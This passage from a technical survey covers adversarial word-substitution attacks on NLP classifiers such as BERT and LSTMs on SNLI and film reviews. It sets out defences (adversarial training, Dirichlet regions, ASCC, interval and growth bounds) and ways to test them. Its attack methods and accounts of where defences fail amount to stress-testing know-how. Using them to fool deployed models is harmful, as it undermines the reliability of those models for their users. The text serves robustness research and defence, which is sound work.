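| Attack used in training | Accuracy, no attack | Under TextGrad | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
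|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% |
| TextFooler | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% |
| TextGrad | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

Each defended model does best against the attack it was trained on. Training with TextGrad carries over better to other attacks, but it lowers accuracy on unedited examples by almost 13 points. Wrong labels may explain part of this drop, because people kept the original label for fewer than half of TextGrad's successful edits. Training a model to keep its answer on the rest teaches it wrong labels. On SNLI, where a small edit changes the correct label more easily, the same training could lower accuracy even more.

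### Training on a region around each word

A defender can train the model on the convex hull of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, instead of on one replacement at a time. The hull contains every weighted average of those embeddings.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, replace each word's embedding with a random point in its region:

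$$\nu = \sum_j \beta_j e_j, \qquad \beta \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$$

The Dirichlet distribution produces positive weights that add up to one. When $\alpha$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on one word, which imitates a real substitution. When it is large, the point lies near the average of all the synonyms. From each random point, gradient steps adjust the weights to increase the loss while staying within the region, and the model trains on all the points along the way. Since every synonym with a positive weight receives part of the update, their embeddings move together.

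When the trained model classifies a pair, it draws 16 random versions of it and averages its predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. If an attacker has replaced "couch" with "settee", these draws come from the region around "settee", which may overlap little with the region around "couch". Zhou and colleagues therefore enlarge the training region to include synonyms of synonyms, at less than half the weight. On film reviews, accuracy under a genetic attack fell by 45 points without this enlargement and by 35 without the gradient steps.

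These are their results on SNLI, with accuracy under attack measured on 1,000 test pairs. PWWS is a greedy attack that replaces words with synonyms, and the genetic attack is Alzantot and colleagues' method without its language-model filter.

| Training | Decomposable attention, no attack | PWWS | Genetic | BERT, no attack | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 81.9% | 20.5% | 6.7% | 90.5% | 42.6% | 19.9% |
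| adversarial examples | 81.9% | 71.7% | 65.2% | 89.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| random synonyms | 80.3% | 67.2% | 30.6% | 89.9% | 72.7% | 27.0% |
| interval bounds | 77.3% | 72.8% | 70.5% | – | – | – |
| Dirichlet regions | 80.2% | 77.4% | 74.6% | 89.3% | 71.7% | 61.6% |

Region training lowers ordinary accuracy by less than two points and gives the best results against the genetic attack on both models. The random-synonym results show the risk of relying on a single test. On BERT, this simple defence scores a point higher than region training under PWWS but more than 34 points lower under the genetic attack.

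Neither attack uses gradients, and the genetic attack draws its replacements from the kind of neighbour list that the defence trained on. The protection shrinks when an attacker uses other words. TextFooler, for example, considers up to 50 neighbours per word instead of eight. BERT's accuracy on film reviews under this attack is 10.3% without a defence and 28.0% with Dirichlet regions, according to *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025).

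ASCC, by Dong and colleagues, searches the same kind of region but adds the entropy penalty that favours single words over mixtures. They tested it on SNLI and film reviews with four architectures. Its word vectors also make a standard model more robust without any other defence. However, Bouri and Saoud list its accuracy under TextFooler as only 19.4%. In tests by Hou and colleagues on SST-2, ASCC kept 14.6% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly less than the undefended model, and gained only one to two points under TextGrad and BERT-Attack. The gain was larger on AdvGLUE, a ready-made collection of attacked texts, where accuracy rose from 30.6% to 40.3%.

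The method assumes that substituting any word in the region leaves the label unchanged. For inference, this can be false, because replacing "kid" with "girl" in a hypothesis can turn entailment into neutral. If the neighbour list contains that pair, training teaches the model to overlook the difference. To fix its errors on Glockner and colleagues' one-word swaps, the model instead needs to get better at telling similar words apart.

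### Interval bounds

The repairs so far don't rule out errors that the tester's attacks missed. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia et al. (2019) compute limits on the model's output that hold for every combination of allowed replacements. For each number in a word's embedding, they take the smallest and largest values among the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains the embeddings of all the allowed words.

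Take the invented embeddings for "performing", "playing" and "entertaining" from the earlier worked example, and a new model with a single linear layer. To keep the example small, leave out the label "contradiction". The model answers "entailment" if that label's score exceeds the score for "neutral", and the lead is

$$m = 2.5 - 2e_1 - e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two numbers in the embedding.

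| Point | Embedding | Lead of "entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| performing | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| playing | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.9 |
| entertaining | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| worst corner of the box | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.2 |

The box runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. Both numbers have negative weights, so the lead is smallest when both are at their maximum. The lead is still positive there, which proves that none of the three words can change the answer.

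No word lies at that corner, so the bound is stricter than necessary. If the constant were 2.2 instead of 2.5, the leads for the words would be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the model would still be right on all of them. But the lead at the worst corner would be −0.1, so the method could not certify the pair. Using the convex hull of the words would avoid this problem here, because a linear function takes its lowest value over the hull at one of the words. However, a hull is hard to propagate through a deep network, whereas a box can be propagated one layer at a time.

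For a linear layer $Wx + b$ whose inputs lie in a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs lie between $W\mu + b - |W|r$ and $W\mu + b + |W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function that never decreases, applying the function to the two ends of each input range gives the ends of the output range. The smallest and largest products of two uncertain numbers are among the four products of the ends of their ranges. A label's softmax probability is largest when its score is at the top of its range and the other scores are at the bottom of theirs. These rules let Jia and colleagues handle the attention and LSTM layers that SNLI models use.

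The same calculation gives an upper limit $U$ on the loss, and training minimises a mixture of the two:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,U(\theta,x,y)$$

Jia and colleagues start training with the box width and $\kappa$ both at zero and gradually increase them. They also pass the fixed GloVe vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the boxes, so that the model can move synonyms closer together and fit them into smaller boxes.

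On SNLI, where the attacker may edit only the hypothesis, accuracy under attack was 41% with ordinary training, 71% with randomly edited training examples and 75% with certified training. On film reviews, the figures were 8%, 35% and 75%. Certified training improves on random edits by much less on SNLI, probably because a short hypothesis has far fewer possible versions than a film review, which has a median of $10^{31}$, so random edits cover more of them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, training with interval bounds also lowered decomposable attention's accuracy on unedited examples by almost five points.

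The 75% is the share of pairs that survived a particular attack, not the share proved robust. For a given list of replacements, certified accuracy can't exceed the true worst-case accuracy, and accuracy under attack can't fall below it. Reporting both therefore gives a range that contains the true value.

The proof covers only the listed replacements, so it doesn't cover adding "nobody" or deleting a word. If the list contains a swap that changes an inference pair's correct label, the proof can certify a wrong prediction.

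Depth is the main technical obstacle, because interval bounds allow all of a layer's inputs to take their worst values at once, so the ranges widen with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no interval result for BERT because the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become useless. Its own method reaches a certified accuracy of 76.45% on film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

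### Growth bounds

A newer approach limits how fast the output can change. Bouri and Saoud look for numbers $M_{ij}$ that are at least as large as the slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ everywhere in the permitted range. By the mean value theorem, a shift $\delta$ in the input then satisfies

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Training adds the sum of all $M_{ij}$ to the loss as a penalty, which favours models with small slopes. In the linear example, the slopes have sizes 2 and 1, and replacing "performing" with "entertaining" shifts the embedding by (0.4, −0.3). The bound allows the lead to change by $2 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.3 = 1.1$, which could reduce it from 1.0 to −0.1. Because the bound does not account for the direction of the shift, it fails to certify a swap that the interval method certified.

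As a training penalty for an LSTM on film reviews, it took 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds. Accuracy was also higher, at 89.6% without an attack and 77.8% under a genetic attack, compared with 77.6% and 67.8% for interval bounds.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound the second derivatives by numbers $T_{ijk}$, and allow a change of

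$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

This guarantee is looser, although they present it as tighter. $M$ already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only increase it. Any benefit must come from training the model to have less curvature.

The reported gain is also doubtful. Bouri and colleagues give a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a topic-classification dataset, 23.4 points above the first-order method. The 90.7% is accuracy under a query-only attack, counted only over texts the network classified correctly before the attack. The network classified only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so its accuracy under attack over all texts is about 57%. The first-order method's 67.3% is identical to the figure in the 2025 paper, which describes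 sampling test texts at random without selecting those classified correctly. If that figure covers all texts, the older method leads by about ten points, and the same conversion puts it ahead in all twelve comparisons in the 2026 paper.

The experiments in both papers used film reviews and Yahoo! Answers, not SNLI. One could compute their bounds for an LSTM that takes SNLI pairs as input, but there are no results yet on how such a model would perform.

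### Testing a defence

The test should start with a new attack that uses the repaired model's own weights. If the repair is meant to stop triggers, the attacker should search for new triggers for every combination of gold and target label, and the old triggers should serve as a separate, easier test. If the model draws random versions of its input, as in Dirichlet training, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws and try to change the averaged prediction.

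One attack is not enough, and the attacks should take their replacements from different sources. Hou and colleagues attacked several BERT models trained on RTE, the small inference corpus with two labels. The success rates include one query-only attack, TextFooler:

| Training | HotFlip | GBDA | TextGrad | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45.5% | 68.2% | 71.9% | 59.6% |
| attacked examples added | 30.1% | 81.8% | 80.1% | 62.4% |
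| ASCC | 33.7% | 34.7% | 67.5% | 49.4% |

Adding attacked examples made the model more robust to HotFlip, but the other three attacks all succeeded more often than before. A strict tester counts a pair as correct only if every attack on it fails, provided that the edits don't change the correct label.

A weak result from a gradient attack may mean only that the gradients have become uninformative, by accident or because a developer manipulated them. The clearest sign of this is a query-only attack that does better than a gradient attack with the same permitted edits. On SST-2, ASCC cut GBDA's success rate from 85.7% to 27.7%, while the success rate of a query-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation rose from 86.0% to 91.7%. These two attacks permit different edits, so the contrast justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the gradients became uninformative. HotFlip's success rate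 also rose, from 56.1% to 61.6%, and TextGrad still succeeded on 92.0% of sentences, so the gradients at real words remained useful. GBDA more likely failed because it relies on mixtures of embeddings, which ASCC trains the model to resist.

Because SNLI hypotheses are short, a tester can check the attack more directly by running the model on every permitted single-word edit and counting how often the gradient attack missed an edit that causes an error. Giving the gradient attack more steps and restarts should also make it stronger. If it still finds few errors while the exhaustive search finds many, the attack is inadequate and its results don't show that the model is robust.

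Testers should report accuracy without an attack alongside every robustness figure, because a model that always answers "neutral" is useless but survives every label-preserving attack on neutral pairs. They should also include pairs in which the edit does change the label, such as Glockner and colleagues' swaps of one country for another, because a model that has merely become insensitive to word changes will keep its old answer and be wrong.
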